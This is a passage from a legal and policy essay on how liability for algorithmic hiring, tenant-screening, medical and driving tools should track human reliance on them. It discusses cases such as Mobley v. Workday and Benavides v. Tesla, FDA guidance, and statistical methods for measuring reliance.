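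Chang proposes using "decisional weight" to separate agents from companies that only supply tools. A company that supplies a searchable list of candidates, without scores, carries none, while one whose software rejects people before any human sees them carries a lot. Cases in between are harder. HiredScore, for example, which Workday acquired in 2024, makes recommendations for recruiters to review. If recruiters almost never override a recommendation, Chang would give it the same weight as an automatic rejection and treat the company that supplies it as an agent, but not if recruiters use it as one input among several.

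This comes closer to a true reliance rule than anything in Colorado's Act or Judge Lin's ruling. Its drawback, as with other rules based on actual reliance, is that Workday could be the agent of one employer and not of another that bought the same product. Chang partly avoids this by letting plaintiffs use evidence such as marketing that promises to cut recruiters' screening time by some percentage, since a company that advertises this has invited the reliance. But Chang also accepts statistics showing that employers never interview anyone below a certain score, a practice the company might have had nothing to do with.

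Chang doesn't say how rare overrides would have to be, or how a court should distinguish recruiters who click "accept" without checking from careful ones who seldom find a mistake.

The court has not needed to know how often recruiters follow Workday's recommendations. In July 2025, it added HiredScore's features to the group action. Workday could exclude a customer only by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never used the AI features to score or screen candidates. An employer whose recruiters overruled half the recommendations would remain in the case.

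Chang also mentions a lawsuit that doesn't depend on the tool's role in the decision. In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold AI, another company that ranks candidates for recruiters, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law, without claiming that it was an employer's agent. Chang places Eightfold lower than Workday on the scale of decisional weight because it only recommends. Whatever the lawyers' motives were, the choice of statute makes sense for such a tool, because the duties of a company that sells reports on people, like those Equifax breached, don't depend on how closely the buyer follows the report.

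Chang argues that liability as agents would not ruin software companies, because staffing agencies have faced it for decades and companies like Workday can negotiate indemnity clauses with their customers. Colorado's legislature took a different view of those clauses, and its view seems stronger for discrimination. If Workday can make each employer cover its losses, liability costs it little and gives it little reason to improve its software.

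### Who turned the tenant away?

Landlords often buy reports on whether to accept an applicant. When someone challenges a refusal, the company that sold the report usually says the landlord made the decision. Two federal courts considered this defence in July 2023 and reached different results.

In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*, Carmen Arroyo wanted her adult son to move into her apartment after an accident left him unable to walk or speak. Her landlord used CoreLogic's screening product, CrimSAFE, which reported that her son had a disqualifying criminal record. The record was a dropped shoplifting charge. Arroyo and a fair-housing group sued CoreLogic, arguing that screening out people with criminal records disproportionately excluded Black and Latino tenants.

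The court allowed the housing claims to proceed in 2019 but ruled for CoreLogic on them after a trial. The landlord had chosen which kinds of offence CoreLogic's product, CrimSAFE, should flag and how far back it should look, and decided what to do about a flag. CrimSAFE matched public records to the landlord's criteria, much like the spreadsheet in *Mobley*.

In *Louis v. SafeRent*, Mary Louis applied for an apartment in Massachusetts with good references from a previous landlord and a housing voucher that would have covered most of her rent. SafeRent's software gave her a low score, and the building's management company turned her down. When she appealed, the management company said it couldn't override the result. She and other tenants argued that the score gave too much weight to old debts and too little to vouchers, and that this harmed Black and Hispanic applicants in particular.

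SafeRent argued that it didn't decide who got an apartment. The judge rejected that argument as a reason to dismiss the federal housing claims, because the tenants alleged that SafeRent alone chose what went into the score and how much each item counted. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, so no court decided whether it was liable. It also agreed to stop scoring applicants with vouchers for five years unless independent experts had validated the score.

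The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the CoreLogic ruling followed a trial while the SafeRent ruling came before any evidence, and because CoreLogic's customer had set its own criteria while SafeRent's allegedly had not. But they don't fit well with the idea that responsibility grows with reliance. Arroyo's landlord had chosen a setting that hid the details of criminal records from its leasing staff, so they could see that CrimSAFE had flagged her son but not why. The staff had little choice but to follow the result, but the court still treated the decision as the landlord's, because the landlord had chosen both the criteria and the setting.

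A court can apply all of these tests except Chang's without finding out how often people follow the tool. Under Colorado's law, the court has to decide whether the score was more than a trivial factor, whether it affected the outcome and whether the developer intended that use. In *Mobley*, it has to decide whether the employer handed over part of the hiring process. Workday could be the agent of two employers even if one's recruiters follow its recommendations in 60% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, and the other's do so in 99%.

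## How do medicine and driving law treat reliance that the maker intends?

A developer knows how heavily it intends customers to rely on its tool, though it may know little about how heavily they actually do. American rules on medical software and British rules on self-driving vehicles both base duties on the developer's intention, which a regulator can examine before anyone uses the product.

### The "rely primarily" test

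In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is ordinarily a medical device, and its maker may have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective before selling it. In 2016, Congress exempted some "clinical decision support" software, which gives health professionals information or advice about a patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised twice in January, explains that a tool is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

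1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so does not intend her to "rely primarily" on it.

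The fourth criterion sets a threshold for reliance. If a maker intends doctors to rely primarily on its tool, it has the duties of a device manufacturer. It avoids those duties if it intends doctors to use their own judgment and the tool meets the other three criteria. The fourth criterion does not affect the outcome for much of the best-known medical AI, because a tool that reads scans fails the first criterion however carefully a radiologist checks its reports.

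The maker can't meet the fourth criterion just by telling doctors to think for themselves. The FDA recommends that it explain in plain language:

- what the tool is for, who should use it and for which patients;
- what information the tool needs about a patient, and how to obtain it;
- how the algorithm works in general, what data it rests on and how it performed in clinical studies;
- what the doctor needs to know about this particular patient, including any data that are missing or look wrong.

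These are recommendations, and a maker may use other means to let doctors review the tool's advice.

Two of the agency's examples show that whether a tool is exempt can depend on the explanation that comes with it. One tool lists treatment options for kidney failure. It is exempt because it names the practice guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's details match them and points out gaps in the medical record. Another tool, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, suggests what to do after a mammogram. The doctor has plenty of time to consider the suggestions, but the maker hasn't adequately told her which information the tool takes from the record, what kinds of patient it learned from or which variables mattered most. The tool is a device because she can't tell whether its advice suits her patient. The lender's scoring tool would fail for the same reason, since the officer saw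 a score of 38 without learning that it was based on an unpaid loan.

The FDA also treats software for urgent decisions as a device, mainly because an explanation is useless to someone with no time to read it. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. Any tool that raises an alarm about a stroke or sepsis therefore counts as a device. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can go unregulated, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

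Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's commentary, calls the FDA's claim about automation bias controversial. It notes that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the FDA's only cited support is a 2004 aeronautics paper, which is weak evidence of how doctors behave. But the FDA hardly needs the claim, because a doctor with thirty seconds to decide can't review the basis of a recommendation even if she has no bias.

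The agency also considers how automated the software is, though it sets no scale for this. A tool that offers a ranked list of treatments can qualify, but a tool generally can't if it issues a specific directive or if its maker intends it to replace or direct the doctor's judgment.

### What changed in 2026

Until January 2026, the FDA's 2022 guidance treated a tool as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options, and it treated most risk scores as devices too. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against a tool that makes only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets all the other criteria. Its examples of such tools include several risk scores.

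Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that such tools still fail the third criterion. The FDA has merely chosen to leave them alone and could change its mind. The National Law Review adds that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. This could be a serious gap, because a doctor most needs to check a tool when it wrongly presents one option as the only one.

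In its 2026 guidance, the FDA also asks for less detailed explanations than it seemed to in the previous version, and it moves the discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the lighter disclosure for companies with complex or secret algorithms. But they note that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, and question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

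The change to single recommendations probably affects reliance the most. A doctor who sees four treatments has to choose one, which gives her some reason to think about the patient. If she sees only one, she can just accept it. So the FDA now allows designs that make deference more likely, and preventing it depends more on the maker's explanation. A shorter explanation isn't necessarily worse for this purpose, since a busy doctor is more likely to read half a page than forty pages.

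### The same tool in two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals buy the exempt kidney tool. At one, a specialist checks each suggestion against the guidelines, while at the other, an overworked clinician accepts the tool's first suggestion every time for a year. The tool is exempt in both hospitals because the test depends on what the maker intended and how it designed the software. In experiments, clinicians have followed wrong advice from software, which suggests that the second hospital is quite realistic.

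Because the classification depends on what the maker intends, as under the AI Act, the maker can know its duties before it sells the software. The FDA can also check the classification by reading the label and trying the software, without finding out how thousands of wards use it.

But the test is whether a doctor could review the advice, and the danger to patients depends on whether she does. The FDA says that some makers may need to test their tools on users, which could show that doctors don't understand an explanation but is less likely to show that they will stop reading it after six months. The exemption also doesn't settle who has to pay if a patient is harmed, so a patient at the second hospital could still sue the maker for negligence.

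### Tools that no clinician checks

Some makers openly intend doctors to rely on their software completely. LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), which the FDA authorised in 2018, screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. No clinician has to interpret the photographs, and most family doctors couldn't do so reliably.

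The maker tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. It detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. If a clinic screens 1,000 patients and 100 have more than mild disease, the system will miss about 13 of them, and the clinic will tell those patients to come back in a year. The maker can't blame a reviewer for missing these mistakes, because no reviewer was supposed to catch them.

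Digital Diagnostics, the company behind the system, says it accepts liability for wrong results when a clinic uses the system as labelled, and it carries malpractice insurance. The limit to labelled use is important because a clinic can still cause harm by screening someone the label excludes or by losing a referral.

The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of American doctors, wants a general rule that developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for harm that results directly from a system's failure or misdiagnosis. Its 2019 policy adds that they should carry suitable insurance. The association reasons that developers are best placed to manage the risk. It also wants liability to fall on anyone who forces doctors to use an AI system and so prevents them from reducing its risks.

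This policy isn't law, and the association has an obvious interest in moving liability away from its members. Its argument is still good for eye screening, because the developer can improve the system, measure its error rate and spread the cost of mistakes over every test it sells, while a family doctor can do little except decide whether to use it. The argument is weaker for a tool that a doctor is supposed to supervise, because she has some power to prevent the harm.

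Utah is testing a middle course, in which reliance increases in planned steps. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, in which Nolla Health's AI can prescribe acne treatments from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample.

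Each step reduces what the physician can prevent. If the AI chooses the wrong cream for the 50th patient, the physician can stop the prescription. For the 300th, she can correct the mistake only afterward, when the patient may already be using the cream, and for the 5,000th, she will probably never see it. It would make sense for liability to follow the same steps, with the physician liable for careless approvals in the first stage and the company liable for nearly everything in the last. But Utah's schedule governs who checks the prescriptions, which doesn't by itself determine who is liable.

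An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from another company, Doctronic, renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Doctronic has said it has malpractice insurance covering the AI. The insurance makes an injured patient more likely to receive compensation, although an insurer normally pays only if the company it insures is liable.

Staged checks also depend on the quality of the first stage. If the physician approves 100 prescriptions without reading them, the AI will appear to have a perfect record, but the state will have no good reason to trust it with the next 400 patients.

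### The person in the driving seat

Britain has gone further by putting the transfer of responsibility into statute. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. The Act's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

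Some authorised vehicles will need a person who can take over, known in the Act as the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, she generally commits no offence if the vehicle speeds or runs a red light, but she keeps other duties, such as having insurance. If the system signals her to take over, it must allow her enough time to do so, and she becomes responsible for the driving again when that time runs out.

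Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the required standard. The government can fine this company, order it to fix problems or withdraw the authorisation. It can be a crime for the company to hide safety information from the regulator. But the Act doesn't simply transfer guilt for driving offences from the user-in-charge to the company.

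The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 handles compensation separately. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to prove that the software was defective before being compensated.

It is much easier to establish that someone was permitted to rely on a system than that they actually did. A British court will need to know whether the vehicle was authorised and whether the system was driving, both of which should be on record, but not whether the user-in-charge was watching the road. Permission is also easier to establish in eye screening, because the label allows a clinic to act on the result without a second opinion.

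But a rule based on permission doesn't cover people who rely on a system without permission, such as the overworked kidney specialist or a driver who treats an ordinary driver-assistance system as self-driving. The British Act partly addresses this by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. Otherwise, the driver of a car with only driver assistance remains responsible for how it is driven, and a claim against the manufacturer has to rest on the general law.

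### Tesla and the driver who looked down

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how the general law can apply in such a case. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to supervise it constantly. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

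Tesla had a strong argument that it never authorised this reliance. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) quotes at length the owner's manual's warnings to watch the road and never depend on the system to avoid a collision. McGee accepted that driving safely was his job. He had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road, and the car had displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake.

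Tesla's manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the evidence showed that the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often got it back by pulling over, putting the car into park and setting off again. Tesla recorded this but didn't retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the system.

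Tesla had also encouraged people to expect more than the manual promised. It claimed in one commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Nobody showed that McGee had seen the commercial, but he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee because everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom replied that the danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which wasn't so obvious. She also found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had led drivers to become complacent and rely on it too much.

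In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone to punish its conduct, which was more than four-fifths of Tesla's $243 million total.

McGee's reliance counted against both him and Tesla. He was careless to depend on a system he knew he had to supervise, and Tesla was at fault for designing and selling it in a way that made such carelessness likely. If he had relied on it more heavily, his own share of the fault might well have gone up. A jury that divides fault this way has to consider who caused the reliance as well as how heavy it was, so the developer's share doesn't simply grow with reliance.

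It may also have mattered that the victims, Benavides Leon and Angulo, had never agreed to rely on Autopilot, and that nothing they did made the crash more likely. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, by contrast, the driver had been drinking and the jury didn't blame Tesla at all, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*.

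Judge Bloom refused to set aside the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

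The fullest case against the verdict is the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which other business groups joined. The victims' lawyers had argued that the car should have had three more safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these weren't standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars stop for dangers that weren't there. It also argues that manufacturers will add fewer safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for leaving out others.

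The Chamber's point about braking is fair, since a system that often brakes for no reason can cause accidents. Its argument about the block on unsuitable roads is less convincing. The victims' lawyers pointed out that Cadillac already had such a restriction, and that federal safety investigators had recommended one to Tesla and other carmakers in 2017. Tesla had itself decided which roads were suitable and specified them in its manual.

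Causation is harder for the victims to prove. Their own experts accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and drivers without it have also run the stop sign at that junction. If he would have looked down anyway, his reliance on Autopilot made no difference, and blocking Autopilot on that road might not have saved anyone.

The Chamber also argues that drivers in 2019 knew they had to supervise such systems. That would be a good answer if Tesla had had to guess how its customers behaved. But McGee's car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for repeated inattention, and each time it let him switch the system back on.

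## How can reliance be measured?

McGee's car recorded every time Autopilot locked him out, so Tesla had direct evidence of how he used it. A loan officer leaves much less evidence. The lender's records may show that she refused an applicant ninety seconds after a score of 38 appeared, but not whether she would have refused without the score. Researchers can estimate this in several ways, but the methods that need the least data are the easiest to misread.

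### Agreement, overrides and time

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the tool's recommendation. Anyone with a record of both can calculate it. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on how well people judge when to follow AI advice, and eight of them reported the agreement rate.

How often deployers agree with a model doesn't by itself show how heavily they rely on it. Suppose a tool recommends refusing 300 applicants at each of two lenders, and each lender refuses 285 of them. Both lenders agree with the tool 95% of the time, but one lender's officers might have refused most of these applicants without the tool, while the other's might have approved most of them.

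For a yes-or-no decision, the override rate is the remainder, which is 5% at both lenders. It is more useful when the log contains more than a count. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording how people and AI agents work together, would keep the original output, the reviewer's name, her change, her reason and the time. It also has an optional flag for whether she changed the decision or only its wording. If an officer rewords the tool's refusal letter but still follows its recommendation, counting her edit as an override would make the lender's reliance look lower than it is.

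*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the tool's measured error rate, and concludes that someone who never overrides a tool known to make errors isn't reviewing it. That conclusion is too strict when the person has seen few recommendations. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, someone who has seen 50 of them has about a 60% chance of not having met an error yet. After 500, the chance is below 1%. An override rate that matches the error rate doesn't prove much either. If 15 of 300 recommendations were wrong, a lender could override 15 correct ones and accept every mistake.

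Measuring review time requires only a record of when the officer opened the file and when she decided. The measure is better for ruling out careful review than for proving it. An officer who spends ninety seconds on a forty-page file can't have read it all, but one who has the file open for twenty minutes may not have been reading it. Even an officer who reads every page may then follow the score regardless.

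Measurements of review time also depend on when timing starts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes ways to measure how well people check AI agents that do research inside AI companies. One is the total time from an agent's action to a person's correction, including the wait between an automated warning and the human review. If warnings suddenly multiply, this time may increase because the queue is longer, even if nobody is reviewing more carefully.

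### Asking for a first opinion

A lender can learn more by having officers record one decision before they see the score and a final one after. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way.

The simplest measure from such data is the switch fraction, the share of all decisions that change after the advice. The measure that Guo and colleagues use counts only the cases in which the person and the tool disagreed. In the earlier example, an officer disagreed with the tool about ten files in 100 and switched to its advice on eight, so her switch fraction is 8% but her reliance is 80%. The switch fraction shows how many applicants were affected, while reliance shows how often she follows the tool when it contradicts her. A law limiting "switching" would need to specify which measure applies.

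The main problem is that asking officers for a first opinion changes how much they rely on the tool, because an officer who has to commit herself has a reason to read the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends the practice as a way to improve oversight. A lender's test may therefore understate how much its officers rely on the tool on an ordinary day. The published experiments are also a poor guide for the lender, because 20 of the 22 used lay people or online crowd workers instead of professionals.

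If the officer and the tool both give numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the officer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 40%, the tool puts it at 80%, and she settles on 70%. She has moved 30 points out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 30/40 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure.

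The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and researchers treat unusual answers differently. If the officer had moved away from the tool's advice, from 40% to 30%, her weight would be −0.25. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* changed all negative values to 0, so it would do the same with hers. The formula in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* ignores the direction of movement, so it would give her 0.25, as if she had partly followed the advice.

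The method of averaging can matter even more. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts for an imaginary city and then saw advice labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When the researchers fitted a single weight for each source across all the forecasts, the city's system had the most influence, at 0.65, against 0.55 for each of the others. When they averaged each person's weight of advice instead, the city's system had the least, at 0.38, against 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the expert.

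This can happen because the fitted weight depends more on cases where the advice was far from the first estimate. Suppose the officer above has one other file, where she estimates 50%, the tool gives 60% and she doesn't move. Her two weights are 0.75 and 0, which average 0.375. But a single weight fitted to both files by least squares, the standard method, is about 0.71, because the file with the 40-point gap counts sixteen times as much as the one with the 10-point gap. A developer and a claimant could therefore each choose the method that favoured their side.

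A high weight of advice also doesn't mean the decision changed. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 50%, raising the risk estimate from 40% to 70% turns an approval into a refusal. Raising it from 10% to 40% is just as large a shift, but the applicant still gets the loan.

### Planting errors

A lender can also test its officers by giving them files in which it knows the tool's recommendation is wrong and counting how many errors they accept. This doesn't require a first opinion, and it tests for the mistake that led the lender to refuse the applicant a loan. The lender has to use invented applicants or correct the decisions before they take effect.

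*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes a similar test for AI companies, in which someone plants flaws in AI agents' work and measures the share that gets past both automated monitors and human reviewers. It reports that nobody has run such a test on the human reviewers, or at least that nobody has shared one publicly.

Such tests are usually small, which makes the results imprecise. Suppose officers accept 28 of 40 planted errors, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with this result, runs from about 55% to 82%. If a law gave developers extra duties once deployers accepted 75% of errors, this test couldn't show whether the lender had reached that threshold. To narrow the interval to about five points either way, the lender would need to plant roughly 320 errors. That may be realistic for a large bank but not for a small one, and officers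 who meet that many planted errors may well start looking for them.

The 70% also isn't all due to the tool, since the officers might have decided some of those files wrongly without it. If a similar group of officers who never saw the tool's output got 20 of the same 40 files wrong, the tool would account for only about eight of the 28 mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore recommends that reviewers periodically look for planted faults without help.

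Finally, the test covers only cases in which the tool is wrong. An officer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect result.

### Withholding the output

The strongest evidence comes from hiding the tool's output in randomly chosen cases and comparing those decisions with the ones made when the output was shown. This is the closest practical substitute for seeing what would have happened without the tool.

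The two lenders described earlier each refused 285 of 300 applicants. Suppose each lender also had a randomly chosen group of 300 other applicants whom the tool would have recommended refusing, but its officers never saw the recommendations. One lender, the strict lender, still refused 240 of them, while the other, the lenient lender, refused only 120.

| | Strict lender | Lenient lender |
|---|---|---|
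| Refused with the tool | 285 of 300 (95%) | 285 of 300 (95%) |
| Refused without the tool | 240 of 300 (80%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Net effect of the tool | 15 points | 55 points |
| Share of decisions changed | 15% to 25% | 55% to 65% |
| Share of disagreements in which the lender followed the tool | 75% to 100% | 92% to 100% |
| Share of refusals caused by the tool | 16% to 21% | 58% to 63% |

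The agreement rates are identical, but the tool's net effect is almost four times as large at the lenient lender. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since the 95% intervals are about 10 to 20 points for the strict lender and 49 to 61 for the lenient one.

The net effect is only the minimum share of decisions that the tool changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. At the strict lender, the tool might have turned 45 approvals into refusals and changed nothing else, which would be 15% of the 300. Or it might have turned 60 approvals into refusals and 15 refusals into approvals, which would be 75 changed decisions, or 25%. A low score could lead to an approval if, for example, it surprised the officer, and she checked the file more carefully and found a bank letter she would otherwise have missed. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives a general method for calculating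 limits on this share. Even a perfect experiment usually can't narrow them to a single figure, because nobody can observe the same applicant both with and without the tool.

The last row of the table matters most to an individual who sues. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. The tool probably caused any given refusal at the lenient lender, but probably didn't at the strict one. The 95% agreement rate alone could not have shown whether the tool was the probable cause, though a court would still want evidence about the particular file.

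The row on disagreements is less decisive because the two ranges overlap. The tool contradicts the strict lender's officers less often, but when it does, they may give way as readily as the lenient lender's officers.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed about 1,900 cases from a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to require cash bail from people who had been arrested. The judge saw a risk-assessment tool's recommendation in roughly half of the cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of those where the judge didn't. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10. Someone who saw only the 75.5% figure might have overestimated how much the judge relied on the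 tool.

Withholding a tool's output can still give misleading results if people change as they use the tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with this possibility. Suppose the lenient lender's officers have learned the tool's patterns after a year of use, and now refuse 200 of the 300 even when they can't see the score. The trial would show a net effect of 28 points, although the tool's full effect, compared with never having had it, is still 55. If officers had instead become worse at reading files, their decisions without the score would be worse than before the lender bought the tool, and the trial would make the tool look more useful than it is.

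Wang and Baiocchi therefore recommend randomising decision-makers instead of individual cases. Some officers would always have the tool, some would never have it, and the rest would start or stop at different times. This design can separate the effect of first seeing the tool from the effects of getting used to it and of losing it, but it requires more officers than a small lender employs. Under any design, the system has to record the recommendations it hides, or nobody will know which applicants it would have refused.

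*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) makes the related criticism that most such studies treat a judge's tendency to follow a tool as fixed. If such tendencies vary with circumstances, a lender's reliance in March may not reliably predict its reliance in November.

Some institutions will hesitate to hide a score they think is useful, and showing staff a false one would be worse. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided both problems. For a selective American university, they built two models that were about equally accurate but put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. No applicant was knowingly given a worse model, though some got a higher score by chance.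 On average, the higher score made no meaningful difference to the chance of admission.

This comes close to measuring reliance directly, since only the score changes. But it can't detect influence that the two models share. If both gave low scores to applicants from small schools and the officers followed them, swapping one model for the other wouldn't change their decisions about those applicants.

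A tool can also affect results without anyone following it. In the *Better Together?* (2025) experiment, child-protection workers achieved better outcomes when they had access to a risk score, although they didn't direct more investigations at the children with higher scores. They used other information to choose better cases. A trial that measured only outcomes would show a large effect here, but that effect wouldn't be deference to the score.

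### Relying and relying well

None of these figures shows whether the officer was right to follow the tool. Researchers call reliance "appropriate" when people follow good advice and reject bad advice, but their definitions differ.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use two measures, both of which require a first opinion and the correct answer:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person follows the tool, out of those where she was wrong at first and the tool was right.
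- Relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps to her own view, out of those where she was right at first and the tool was wrong.

In the earlier example, the tool is right about 90 applicants in 100 and an officer about 80. They disagree about 20, and the tool is right about 15 of those. Suppose an officer called Ana follows the tool on 12 of those 15 and keeps her own view on three of the other five. Her relative AI reliance is 80% and her relative self-reliance is 60%. Ben, who starts with the same opinions, follows the tool on nine of the 15 and on all of the other five, so his figures are 60% and 0%. Both follow the tool in 14 of the 20 disagreements, so both have a reliance of 70%. But Ana is right about 90 applicants and Ben about 84.

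Guo and colleagues explain such differences with their perfectly rational decision-maker. If the files contain enough to settle every disagreement, she would follow the tool in exactly 15 of the 20 and get 95 applicants right. If she had to follow it in only 14, as Ana and Ben do, she could still get 94 right. So one of Ben's 11 avoidable errors comes from how often he follows the tool, which Guo and colleagues call "reliance loss". The other ten come from following it in the wrong cases, which they call "discrimination loss".

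By their definition, Ben slightly under-relies on the tool, because he follows it 70% of the time and the ideal is 75%. But he accepted all of its mistakes, and Schemmer and colleagues would count each acceptance as over-reliance. If a law penalised "over-reliance" without defining it, a court would have to choose between these two descriptions of Ben.

If most AI advice is right, people can raise a combined score for appropriate reliance just by accepting more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people got no better at telling good advice from bad. They overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring a person's general readiness to accept advice separately from their ability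 to tell good advice from bad.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a simpler approach, in which some researchers ask only whether people do better with AI than without it. This is a sensible way to decide whether to buy a tool, but it doesn't show whose error harmed a particular applicant.

A rule for when a developer's duties begin should be based on plain reliance, and preferably on the net effect. Under a rule based on appropriate reliance, a developer might escape its duties because its customers used the tool well, even though its next coding fault would reach just as many people.

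Appropriate reliance is more useful for dividing blame after something has gone wrong. Schemmer and colleagues point out that it matters a great deal ethically whether the AI's advice changed a correct decision or the person would have been wrong anyway. If Ben would have approved the applicant but refused him because of the score, the developer's error changed the outcome and Ben failed to catch it. The error made no difference if Ben would have refused the applicant anyway.

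Appropriate reliance is also harder to measure, because someone has to know the right answer. When a lender refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A randomised trial can partly solve this problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool made no significant difference to the judge's error rate, even though they couldn't tell which individual decisions were wrong. Errors of fact are easier to identify. The bank letter proves that the applicant had repaid his old loan, whether or not he would have repaid a new one.

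### Who has the data?

The lender usually has the final decisions, the officers' notes and any first opinions. The developer may have the scores and timestamps if it runs the tool on its own servers, but it may have nothing if the lender runs the tool itself. Since even the agreement rate requires both scores and decisions, a developer often can't measure its customers' reliance without their help.

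An applicant is less able to measure reliance than either company. In Europe he can ask for the data held about him, but not for the other applicants' files he would need to see a pattern. In an American lawsuit he can demand relevant records from the company he is suing and subpoena them from others. Mobley didn't sue the employers, so his lawyers may need subpoenas to find out what recruiters did with Workday's recommendations.

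Regulators have an easier task under the EU's AI Act because they can demand to see the logs of high-risk systems. The Act requires these systems to record events automatically, and developers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But the logs may contain only the system's output, and not what the person using the system thought before seeing it or eventually decided.

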